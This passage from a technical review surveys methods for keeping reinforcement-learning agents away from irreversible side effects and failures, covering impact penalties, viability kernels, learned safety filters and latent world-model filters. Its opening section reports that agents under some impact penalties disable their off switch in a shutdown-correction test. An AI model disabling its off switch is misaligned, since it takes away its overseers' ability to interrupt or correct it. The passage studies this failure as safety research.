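
Penalties that count only decreases fail this test, because disabling the switch is an increase. Krakovna and colleagues got the same result in a similar test with the inaction baseline. Agents with a relative reachability or AUP penalty disabled the switch if the penalty counted only decreases, but left it alone if the penalty counted all changes. Krakovna and colleagues reported no results for the stepwise baseline, because their method of computing its rollouts assumed deterministic dynamics, and this board is not deterministic.

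They also note that the pattern did not hold on another board, where an interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. The result therefore depends on how the designer represents a shutdown.

Model-free AUP failed Correction for a different reason. It counts all changes, but it compares disabling the switch with a single no-op, after which the agent could still disable the switch. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent keeps running, the two options are worth 250 and 249, so the penalty after scaling and multiplying by 0.67 is only about 0.003.

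At the default weight, the penalty for ending the episode reduces the reward for finishing from 1 to 0.33. This is still far more than 0.003, so the agent disables the switch.

The planning agent instead compares the ends of two nine-step rollouts, one in which it is still running and one in which it has shut down. The penalty is now about 0.67, more than the 0.33 the agent could gain by finishing, so it leaves the switch alone.

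Raising λ does not solve the problem for the model-free agent, because it left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values reaching the goal gives a negative total reward. Since AUP scales the penalty, this limit on λ is the same for any set of random auxiliary rewards and on every board where reaching the goal ends the episode.

This may also explain a disagreement between the two studies. Turner and colleagues found that AUP with the starting-state baseline disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues found that every penalty with this baseline left the switch alone, and they thought this was probably because disabling it was irreversible. But they had also chosen the penalty weight that gave the best hidden score, and on this board an agent with a penalty so large that it never tries to finish can also get the best score.

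### Later tests under more realistic conditions

The first study relied on a perfect simulator, a hidden score for choosing the penalty weight, and a table of reachability between all pairs of states. A designer is unlikely to have any of these outside a gridworld. A designer who had the hidden score could use it as the agent's reward.

In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper on future tasks, the agent learned the effects of doing nothing from its own experience. In states where it had not yet tried doing nothing, it assumed that nothing would change. The results were similar to those with an exact model. The researchers set the penalty's weight to the highest value that still let the agent earn the full task reward, which a designer can observe.

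They repeated the Sushi and Box experiments and added two boards. One is a different vase board, with the vase on the shortest path to the goal. The other is Soko-coin, where the agent must collect two or three coins and may push boxes into places from which it cannot retrieve them. The table shows the average number of mistakes per episode, where a mistake means interference in Sushi and a side effect on the other boards.

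| Agent | Sushi | New vase board | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for keeping the start reachable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

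In deterministic environments, the future-task reward with a baseline creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. These results therefore partly repeat the earlier study, and they confirm that the method can avoid both interference and side effects. But they do not include the original Vase board, where discounted relative reachability had failed with the inaction baseline. The authors support the inaction baseline with worked examples, including the open door, rather than experiments.

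*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) repeated part of the AUP study with a broader measure of success. It assumes that the designer reveals the true reward after ten steps. An agent's score is the true reward it has collected by then, plus the most it could still earn from its current state, with later rewards discounted. This directly measures whether the agent can still do what the designer wants.

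The authors compared AUP with an agent that had no penalty, using 1,000 random true rewards that neither agent had seen. AUP scored higher for 78 per cent of the rewards in Options but only 49 per cent in Damage, where the median difference was almost zero. The authors did not know why the boards differed. When the true reward specifically punished the side effect, AUP had a large advantage on both boards. When they reversed that reward, making the side effect desirable, AUP did only slightly worse than the other agent.

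Unlike in the original study, λ was 0.01, there were 20 auxiliary rewards, and reaching the goal did not end the episode. Turner and colleagues did not repeat Correction, Offset or Interference, so this study provides no new evidence about shutdown or the choice of baseline. They describe the choice of baseline, and of which changes to count, as "more of an art than a science".

Turner's 2022 thesis reprints the original AUP study with small changes, so the reprint is not a new test. Krakovna or Turner was first author on each of these follow-ups, so none is an independent replication.

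The table of all pairs of states was harder to replace. As Krakovna pointed out in 2018, an agent in a realistic environment does not know all the states when it starts training. In the 2020 experiments, the exact method ran out of memory with only three boxes and three coins. Krakovna and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to estimate how easily the agent could get from one state to another. The network could handle the larger board, but it was less reliable. Agents trained with it caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent without the auxiliary reward. Even in Box, where the exact method made no mistakes, they caused 0.22 per episode.

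AUP does not need to compare all pairs of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to much larger boards using a single random auxiliary reward.

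## Learning what is recoverable when the dynamics are unknown

Elimination finds the viability kernel by checking, for every state, whether some action leads to a state still in the set. An agent without a model of the dynamics cannot make this check. It has only the transitions it has experienced or that someone has recorded for it, and a signal when a transition ends in failure.

### Learning from failures

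In *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019), an agent that doesn't know the dynamics estimates how many actions in each state would keep it in the kernel. If a step ends in failure, the agent sets its estimate for that state and action to zero. Otherwise it sets that estimate to its current estimate for the next state. If the estimates start high, the first zero has to come from a failure, and zeros then spread backwards one step at a time.

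On the ramp with three squares, a robot that has five actions and cannot generalise from one square to another must fall five times to learn that every action on the bottom square is fatal. Only then can it treat a slide from the middle square to the bottom as evidence that the middle square is unrecoverable too. Learning this about the middle square takes five more falls, and the top square takes another five.

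Heim and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the estimates for all doomed states reach zero if the agent keeps sampling every state and action at random. The estimates must start high because a mistaken zero would spread like a real one. But high estimates encourage the agent to try dangerous actions. They therefore gave their agent an optimistic version of the safe set for updating its estimates and a cautious version for choosing actions. They also used a statistical model that generalises between similar states.

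In simulation, the agent failed in 8 per cent of its trials, with about 20 crashes in 250 trials of a hovering spaceship and about 40 falls in 500 trials of a running leg. It located the edge of the safe set with few or no failures where the number of safe actions shrank gradually towards the edge, but had to fail many times where the number dropped abruptly. Heim and colleagues could give no guarantee before the estimates had converged, and recommended the method for robots whose failures are costly but not critical. The experiments are dated, since each system's state and action were single numbers, but later methods face the same difficulty.

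### The discounted safety equation

The safety value function V(s), the smallest margin the agent will meet if it does its best, satisfies an equation with more than one solution. According to Ganai and colleagues, Fisac and colleagues proposed a discounted version in 2019 that an agent can learn from experience:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows action a. When γ is 1, this is the original equation. For smaller γ, the present margin l(s) gets some extra weight.

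The extra weight ensures only one solution. Suppose two estimates of V differ by at most 1 in any state. Taking a maximum or a minimum cannot widen the gap, and the first term is the same for both, so after one round of updates the estimates differ by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, the gap is below 0.00003 after 100 rounds, but without discounting it may never close.

To learn without a model, the agent stores a value for each action:

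Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

After each step, the learner moves its estimate of the left-hand side a little towards the right-hand side. This update requires only the state it was in, the margin there, the action it took and the next state.

The disadvantage is that the agent can overlook distant failures. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure, where it is −1. One step before the failure, V is (1 − γ) − γ, or 1 − 2γ. Two steps before, it is (1 − γ) + γ(1 − 2γ), or 1 − 2γ². In general, n steps before the failure,

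V = 1 − 2γⁿ.

This is negative, as it should be for a doomed state, only while γⁿ is above one half.

| γ | Furthest unavoidable failure that makes V negative |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 steps ahead |
| 0.99 | 68 steps ahead |
| 0.999 | 692 steps ahead |

On a ramp seven squares long, with γ at 0.9, the top square has a value of about 0.04, so a filter based on V would wrongly let the robot drive onto it. The present margin is never smaller than the smallest margin still to come, so giving it extra weight can only raise V. With an exact solution, the filter may therefore accept a doomed state, but it will never reject a safe one.

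A designer can extend the horizon by raising γ, but then the gap between estimates closes more slowly. The designer can also make the margin at failure more negative. If it is −M, the value becomes 1 − (1 + M)γⁿ. To detect a failure 50 steps ahead with γ at 0.9, M must exceed 193. Like the failure penalty in *Safe Value Functions*, M has to grow exponentially with the number of steps before failure.

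The horizons in the table depend on measuring the margin from −1 to 1. Ganai and colleagues instead write the equation with a cost that is zero in every state outside the failure set. If the cost of failure is 1, the value n steps before an unavoidable failure is γⁿ. This never reaches zero, so an exact solution would separate doomed from safe states at any distance. But a learned solution has estimation error, which can easily hide small values. At γ = 0.99, the value 500 steps before failure is only 0.007. The safety filters in the survey also treat any value below a small threshold as safe. With a threshold of 0.05, the filter detects unavoidable failure up to 298 steps ahead at γ = 0.99 and 28 steps ahead at γ = 0.9. Using a cost thus replaces a sharp horizon with a gradual one. The survey likewise describes the discounted solution as a good approximation but not the true reachability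 value.

Discounting also makes it harder to learn a control barrier function. Ganai and colleagues describe an equation whose solution is both a safety value function and a barrier function. The discrete version of this equation requires a discount factor γ of at least 1, but the convergence argument requires γ to be below 1.

Chance causes another difficulty. When outcomes are random, the equation gives an average of worst margins, which does not show whether the agent can avoid failure. One solution is to learn the lowest achievable probability of ever failing:

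φ(s) = 1 in the failure set, and φ(s) = min over a of E[ φ(s′) ] elsewhere.

This is much like undiscounted state reachability, R(x; y), except that the destination is the failure set and the agent tries to avoid it. For the robot on the waxed patch, φ is 0.01 if it leaves at once and then stays on dry floor.

By 2022, researchers had used learned safety values in simulations whose states had up to 112 numbers, including lidar readings, far more than an exact grid can handle. But Ganai and colleagues caution that these methods need many samples and that a neural network can forget what it learned earlier, so designers cannot guarantee safety after a limited amount of training.

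### Penalising failure without knowing the kernel

A designer can also subtract a penalty for failure from the reward and use a standard learning algorithm. If the designer also rewards entropy (randomness in the agent's choice of actions), as Massiani and colleagues do in their 2025 paper, the agent tends to avoid states with few safe actions, without anyone computing the kernel. The entropy of a safe choice is at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions. In the seven-state example, this maximum is ln 4, or 1.39, at the desk and 0 on the brow of the ramp.

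Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes unsafe actions very unlikely, but only for finite, deterministic systems. The penalty also has to rise with the weight on entropy, because a strong enough reward for randomness outweighs any fixed penalty.

The researchers have not proved that the resulting agent can withstand disturbances, but they tested whether it does. They trained an agent to balance a pendulum that fails if it tips beyond 90 degrees. The agent earned more reward the closer the pendulum leaned to 40 degrees, where the motor is too weak to hold it. They trained the agent without noise, then added random disturbances to its actions. Agents trained with a higher weight on entropy kept the pendulum more upright and survived stronger disturbances. The results were similar for a simulated one-legged hopper, although it moved more slowly and sometimes just learned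 to stand still. Both systems have continuous states, which the proofs do not cover. The results concern only the finished policy, and nothing prevents the agent from failing while it learns.

### Failing only inside a model

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method meant to also reduce failures during training. The designer supplies a failure set and some initial data. The agent learns several models of the dynamics from the data and relies on their predictions only where the models agree. It then trains a safety filter entirely inside these models to avoid both the failure set and any region where the models disagree. The agent practises the task in the real environment with this filter in place. The new data improve the models, the region of agreement grows, and the agent trains a new filter that can be less restrictive.

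The agent can learn from imagined falls because the designer defines failure as a condition on the state, such as a pole leaning too far. The agent can use the models to recognise this condition without ever having encountered it.

The filter earns 1 for each step in the trusted, safe region and loses 1/(1 − γ) on leaving it, which ends the simulated run. If it lasts n steps, its total is

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) − γⁿ/(1 − γ) = (1 − 2γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

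Apart from the constant factor, this is the value that the discounted safety equation gives for a margin of ±1, so the discount factor limits this filter's lookahead as well.

The researchers tested the method on a cart that has to balance a pole while moving to a goal, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 numbers in its state and six in its action. Over ten runs on each task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with. On the cart task, it failed at most once per run and earned more reward than the other safe methods. On the walker, it did about as well as an established safe method, but its performance stopped improving early. The researchers consider the difficulty of exploring large state spaces efficiently a limitation of the method. A model-based agent with no safety mechanism earned the most reward on both tasks.

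The Dyna-SAuR paper proves a lower bound on the expected time before the agent leaves the trusted region, but it does not prove that the agent is safe. It acknowledges that safety carries over from the model to the environment only as far as the model is accurate. The failure counts for Dyna-SAuR and its competitors also exclude any failures during the initial data collection.

### Eliminating states from recorded data

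*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids discounting by returning to the elimination of states. Its method, MoViL, learns only from a fixed set of recordings. It starts with all states that are not failures and extends the horizon one step at a time. In round k, it labels a recorded transition as good if there was no violation and the next state survived round k − 1. A neural network then learns to estimate how likely a recorded action from each state is to be good, and the state survives if this probability is at least 0.1.

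MoViL keeps any recorded state that was followed by k recorded steps without a violation, regardless of what the network predicts. A state kept by mistake can still be removed in a later round, but a removal is permanent and can cause the states that lead to the removed state to be removed too.

Since every label is either 0 or 1, the values don't shrink as the horizon grows. Wang and Zhang prove that exact elimination converges to the viability kernel, assuming the set of non-failure states is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the dynamics are continuous. For the learned version, they prove that every surviving state can avoid failure for k steps, provided the dynamics are deterministic and the network never overestimates the probability by 0.1 or more. Nobody can verify the limit on overestimation from a finite set of recordings, because it must hold in every state that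 survived the previous round.

The learned set also depends on what people or agents did in the recordings. Suppose they reversed from the brow of the ramp only one time in twenty and otherwise slid down. The true probability of a good action there is 0.05, so an accurate network would remove the brow from the set, although it is in the kernel. The protection for recorded states might keep the exact positions from which someone reversed in the set, but not the positions between them.

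Wang and Zhang tested the learned set on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around a circular obstacle. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the learned set and one computed on a grid, averaged over three runs. Overlap is the states in both sets as a share of the states in at least one.

| Method | Overlap with the grid's safe set | Doomed states called safe | Safe states called doomed | Training time |
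|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR, discounted, from the same data | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI, with known dynamics | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

FISOR missed more of the safe set, but it never classified an unrecoverable state as safe, and avoiding that error matters more when failure is serious. Wang and Zhang attribute its conservative errors to the discounted equation. But discounting can only raise V, so if FISOR solved an equation of the form above exactly, it would err by classifying unrecoverable states as safe. A more likely cause is that it underestimates the value of the best available action, which it has to infer from recorded actions.

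MoViL's overlap with the grid passed 99 per cent after eight rounds and levelled off at about ten, so whether this car can avoid failure is usually determined within ten steps. A discounted method with γ = 0.99 can look much further ahead. The test is therefore good evidence that MoViL can learn a safe set from recordings, but weak evidence that it handles long horizons better than discounted methods do.

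The other experiments covered 17 simulated robot and driving tasks, with 60 episodes of each. MoViL and a competing method, GSCO, both stayed within the permitted average cost of 10 per episode on every task, but MoViL averaged more reward and had lower costs. The stated aim was to avoid every violation, but MoViL still averaged a cost of about 0.4 per episode on the robot tasks. When its first-choice action fails its safety check, MoViL takes whichever of ten candidates has the lowest predicted cost, and this action may fail the check too.

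### Learning what can be reversed

An agent can learn from a safe return without incurring a failure. If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent gets back to a state it has already visited without failing, it could repeat the loop forever. Every state on the loop is therefore in the viability kernel, and the agent can reach each of them from any other. But an agent that has not returned to a state may just not have found the way back.

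*Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach et al., 2017), an early study of reset policies, trains an agent with two policies, one for the task and one for returning to the start. If the learned value of the reset policy falls too low, the agent abandons the task and goes back. When the only reward for resetting is 1 for reaching the start, this value is a learned estimate of the start's reachability. The agent then stays roughly within G, the set of states from which it can return, and has the same problems as other methods that keep the start reachable.

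An agent can also learn reversibility from the order of events. Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed this method in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), and *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) summarises it. For a move from s to s′, the agent estimates how often s′ came after s in recordings that contain both states. If s′ nearly always came later, the move is probably irreversible, and if it came later about half the time, the move is probably reversible. For example, a broken vase always comes after a whole one, while a robot wandering around a room visits two neighbouring squares in either order. A neural network can learn to predict the order of two states from the recordings, without a failure signal. The agent can then reject a move if the predicted probability that s′ comes later exceeds a threshold.

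Sorstkins and colleagues object that the score depends on how the agent behaved. If a robot always drives from the desk to the dock and never back, the journey looks irreversible. The method also compares only states that occur close together in time, so it can miss a slow way back. Another problem arises when the owner eats the sandwich. Every action the robot could take at that moment leads from an uneaten sandwich to an eaten one, so every action looks irreversible. The score has no baseline that would show that the robot was not responsible.

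Sorstkins and colleagues use counting instead of a network to estimate Φ(s, a), the probability that the agent will be back in state s within K steps of taking action a. The agent loses reward in proportion to 1 − Φ(s, a). They also add a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state if an action turns out much worse than expected. In their main experiments, the rollback happens when the new estimate of the action's value is at least three times as bad as the old one. For example, if the old estimate is −10 and the agent steps off a cliff for a reward of −100, the new estimate is below −30, so the rollback returns it to its previous state.

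The experiments used tabular Q-learning in two small environments, with 100,000 episodes for each agent. In CliffWalking, each step gives a reward of −1, and falling off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. In Taxi, the agent receives −10 for trying to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place.

| Agent | Falls per episode, CliffWalking | Total reward | Illegal actions per episode, Taxi | Total reward |
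|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 2.209 | −399.8 | 110.2 | −1,652.9 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.378 | −427.5 | 111.8 | −1,686.1 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | −174.9 | 0.03 | −551.8 |
| Full method | 0.004 | −179.8 | 0.07 | −567.1 |

The full method reduced both kinds of mistake by more than 99 per cent, but rollback alone did just as well and earned slightly more reward. With learned reversibility alone, the agent did worse than plain Q-learning.

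### Does rollback assume what it is meant to provide?

The rollback operator needs a way to restore the previous state. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that this is realistic in a simulated grid but can be hard in a real system. Their algorithm goes back only after it has taken the action and observed the reward and the next state, so a robot that stepped off a staircase would already have fallen before the algorithm tried to undo the step.

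The published averages suggest that the reported falls exclude those the agent undid. In CliffWalking, the full method took 182.89 steps per episode, including 3.44 rollbacks, and fell 0.0037 times. If rolled-back steps carry no penalty, the penalties for the other steps and the remaining falls add up to −179.8, which is exactly the reported total. The averages for Taxi fit the same calculation. There the agent made 111.5 rollbacks per episode, almost the same as the number of illegal actions by plain Q-learning, so it apparently kept trying illegal actions about as often. An illegal pick-up in Taxi leaves the passenger in place anyway, so rollback removed only the penalty.

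The reduction of over 99 per cent therefore shows how useful it is to be able to undo mistakes, not that an agent can learn which mistakes it can undo. If the designer had an accurate simulator, the agent could try each action there first, and rollback would become a safety filter that looks one step ahead, but the dynamics would then no longer be unknown.

### What the designer must supply

None of these methods needs a formula for the dynamics, but each needs something else in its place.

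| Approach | What the designer says about good and bad | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted safety equation | A margin for each state the agent visits | Experience that includes failures |
| Dyna-SAuR | A failure set | Initial data |
| MoViL | A label for each violation | Recordings in which safe actions are common |
| Reset policy | A state to return to | Practice at returning |
| Order of events | Nothing | Recordings of varied behaviour |
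| Attainable utility preservation (AUP) | Auxiliary rewards, which can be random | The value of doing nothing |
| Relative reachability and future tasks | Target states, perhaps with weights | The outcome of doing nothing |

A failure signal is easy to provide when failure is obvious, as when a robot falls over, but it protects only against failures that trigger it. The impact penalties need no such signal, but they depend on a no-op, the action of doing nothing. An agent can learn the effects of the no-op from experience, as Krakovna and colleagues' future-task agent did. Basic AUP needs only its Q-table, although it failed the off-switch test.

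Learning what the no-op does can be dangerous. To find out what happens when it does nothing at the top of the ramp, the robot has to try it, and it ends up wrecked at the bottom. Similarly, an agent that learns reachability only from its own experience has to break vases to find out that it can't mend them. The designer can reset a gridworld after each episode, but outside a gridworld needs earlier recordings or a model that predicts the outcome correctly the first time.

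Most of these methods also rely on a precise description of the state. The count behind Φ registers a return only when the agent reaches exactly the same state again, and the simulated walker gets its 17 numbers directly from the simulator. A robot with a camera rarely gets the same image twice, so it must first learn which images show the same situation.

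## Learning what is recoverable from images and other raw observations

A robot that sees only images can learn a latent state, a numerical summary of what it observes, and solve the safety equation for that summary instead of the true state. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, call the result a latent safety filter. They wanted to prevent failures that are easy for a person to recognise in an image but hard to describe in a formula, such as sweets spilling from an open bag.

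### From recordings to a filter

The researchers use recordings of a robot's images and actions to train a world model with two parts. An encoder turns each new image, together with the model's prediction for that moment, into a latent state z. A transition model predicts the next latent state from z and an action. The designer does not choose what the numbers in z stand for.

Next, someone labels the recorded images that show a failure. The researchers use these labels to train a classifier that gives each latent state a score l(z), which should be negative for failures and positive otherwise. During training, the loss is max{0, δ − l(z)} for a safe image and max{0, δ + l(z)} for an image of a failure, where δ is a small positive number. If δ is 0.1, a safe image that scores 0.04 has a loss of 0.06, and one that scores 0.1 or more has a loss of 0. Without δ, a classifier that gave every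 image a score of 0 would have zero loss.

In the discounted safety equation, the score replaces the margin and the world model replaces the dynamics. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then solves the equation using runs simulated in the world model. Each run starts from a recorded image, because an arbitrary latent state might not correspond to anything the robot could see. The algorithm learns a safety value V(z) and a recovery policy without causing new real-world failures.

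At run time, the world model predicts the latent state each proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is not above a threshold, the recovery policy takes over. On the real arm, the researchers set the threshold at 0.3 instead of 0.

This filter intervenes at the last moment. A control barrier function would act earlier and more gently, but Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that values learned this way are unsuitable for one. This is partly because the algorithm trains only on the recovery policy's actions, so its estimates are inaccurate for the task controller's actions, which a barrier function has to correct.

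### A car, a stack of blocks and a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car, for which they could compute the exact safe set on a grid. The car drives at 1 m/s and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a car heading for the obstacle's centre can no longer avoid a collision once it is within about half a metre of the edge. The filter received the car's heading and pictures of the scene. The researchers compared it with a filter that learned the same way but used the true state and dynamics.

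| | Filter using images | Filter using the true state |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score (1 is perfect) | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Doomed states called safe, share of all states | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Safe states called doomed, share of all states | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Recoverable starts kept safe by the recovery policy | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

Using images therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in this task. But the world model had learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving, which covered the car's small environment well.

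In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It was allowed to push and tilt the red blocks, so the designer could not simply forbid contact. In one recorded failure, the safety value was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

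Over 50 runs, the filter reduced violations from 18 (36 per cent) to 10 (20 per cent) and raised safe successes from 64 to 80 per cent. If the filter had no effect and the runs were independent, a difference in violations this large would occur about one time in eight, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. An alternative filter, which estimated the risk of failure, was very sensitive to its threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced violations only from 28 to 22 per cent of runs, but raised unfinished runs from 4 to 70 per cent.

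The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The researchers collected 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. They deliberately trained a poor task policy by demonstrating lifts from the closed end of the bag with the opening sealed. With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, a reduction of 63.6 per cent. (The paper prints the rates as 73.4 and 26.4 per cent, but these counts give 73.3 and 26.7.) A difference this large would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. Three of the four remaining failures involved a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

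The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a table covered with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The researchers suggest that the encoder recognised the M&M's bags as similar to Skittles bags, but that the transition model had learned only how Skittles bags move.

### Gaps in the recordings

Nakamura and colleagues tested the effect of incomplete experience by training another world model on recordings in which the car only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter wrongly classified states as doomed if the car could escape only by turning right. The error is on the safe side because the safety value depends on the best available action, and removing an action cannot raise that value.

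Missing data can also cause the opposite error. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a model on recordings in which a car never entered one of two failure regions. When they simulated the car driving into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter trained in such a model can learn to treat driving into the hazard as a way to escape.

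Their solution, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures, much as Dyna-SAuR does. They train several additional networks to predict the next latent state. If u measures how much these networks disagree, the margin becomes

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u exceeds ε. The measure of disagreement leaves out ordinary randomness, such as noise that remains however much data the robot has, because that is not a sign of missing experience.

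The researchers set ε using recordings held back from training. For example, they could find the level that u stays below for 95 per cent of the steps in each recording, then choose an ε at least as high as that level for 95 per cent of the recordings. This limits false alarms in new recordings of the same kind, but not how many unfamiliar predictions the filter will miss, since the researchers have no examples of them to test.

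In 1,000 simulations, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar predictions count as failures, no known failures | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
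| UNISafe, with randomness included in u | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the original filter but intervened about five times as often. Including randomness in u reduced failures slightly further, but the arm then left more than a quarter of its runs unfinished.

Seo and colleagues had a real robot arm replay 50 recorded action sequences that had made a Jenga tower collapse. UNISafe prevented more of these collapses than the original filter did. The researchers say their statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the safety of the whole system.

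### When the model is confidently wrong

Several networks trained on the same recordings can make the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) showed this with a simulated car that entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement score barely changed, and the car using UNISafe hit an obstacle. A car using the method from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) also hit an obstacle. That method adjusts the filter's threshold by comparing the safety value with a new estimate from the next step. Both numbers came from training in the same incorrect world model, so they could match and still be wrong.

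Cao and Bansal instead measure the error of each prediction, which is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the robot's next image. Their filter uses recent errors to choose a radius, then finds the lowest safety value within that radius of the next predicted latent state. When predictions have been accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves much like the original, but it becomes more conservative as errors grow. An upper limit on the radius keeps latent states that make no physical sense out of the search.

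The researchers tested this on a real arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The 480 runs replayed recordings of successes and failures under three conditions: normal operation, a sudden jerk of the dustpan, and images that arrived ten steps late. With late images, the new filter saved twice as many otherwise failing runs as the best competing filter. UNISafe also did well when the dustpan jerked, because it detected that the movement was unfamiliar. In a separate simulation, where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the world model. But it often stalled in situations it classified as unfamiliar, a problem that the replays on the real arm could not reveal.

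Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings they used on the real arm, there is at least a 75 per cent probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than about 54 per cent of the steps in a 200-step run. This guarantee is weak, and it covers prediction errors rather than failures. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false once the filter starts changing the robot's actions. Cao and Bansal state that their method offers no formal guarantee of safety.

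### What a guarantee within a learned representation means

According to Nakamura and colleagues, an exact solution of the latent safety equation would assure a robot's safety only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. In practice, there is not even this assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the learned safety value can all contain errors.

A camera may also fail to capture the relevant fact, such as temperature. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax reached 72°C. With only a colour camera, the safety filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it prevented overheating every time.

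In another of their tests, the robot could see a spill once it happened but not whether an opaque bottle contained rice. The colour-only model gave a spill a probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues also found that using the extra sensors during training can help a robot that later has only a colour camera, although it then acts more cautiously.

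A relevant fact can be visible in the image but missing from the latent state. If an encoder maps a room with a whole vase and a room with a broken one to the same z, every filter based on z must treat the two rooms alike. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how this limits safety filters in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group recorded actions into cells with similar latent states and similar actions, and define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and refuses every unsafe action in the data must also refuse all the safe actions in those cells, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse.

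Trained classifiers can distinguish actions within a cell, so the researchers also tested them. In their experiment, a ball rolls through a maze with a block in a random position. The filter receives camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but the block appears only in the images. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

The same method set each filter's threshold at the 11th lowest score among 598 unsafe actions held back from training. A new unsafe action from the same source then has at most an 11 in 599 chance (1.8 per cent) of scoring below the threshold and getting through.

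| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe because of the block, but accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained partly on safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

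All three filters accepted about 2 per cent of unsafe actions, as intended, when averaged over every kind of hazard. But the filter based on the ordinary world model accepted more than 15 per cent of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. It also failed to distinguish the scenes in any of 600 pairs made to differ only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

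With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter. Collisions with walls fell from 37 to 6 per cent of runs, and collisions with the block fell from 11 to 1 per cent. Mootz and colleagues tested only one environment, and their guarantee applies to the random actions in the recordings, not to actions a planner chooses. A separate encoder also cannot encode anything the camera does not show, such as the temperature of the wax.

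### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

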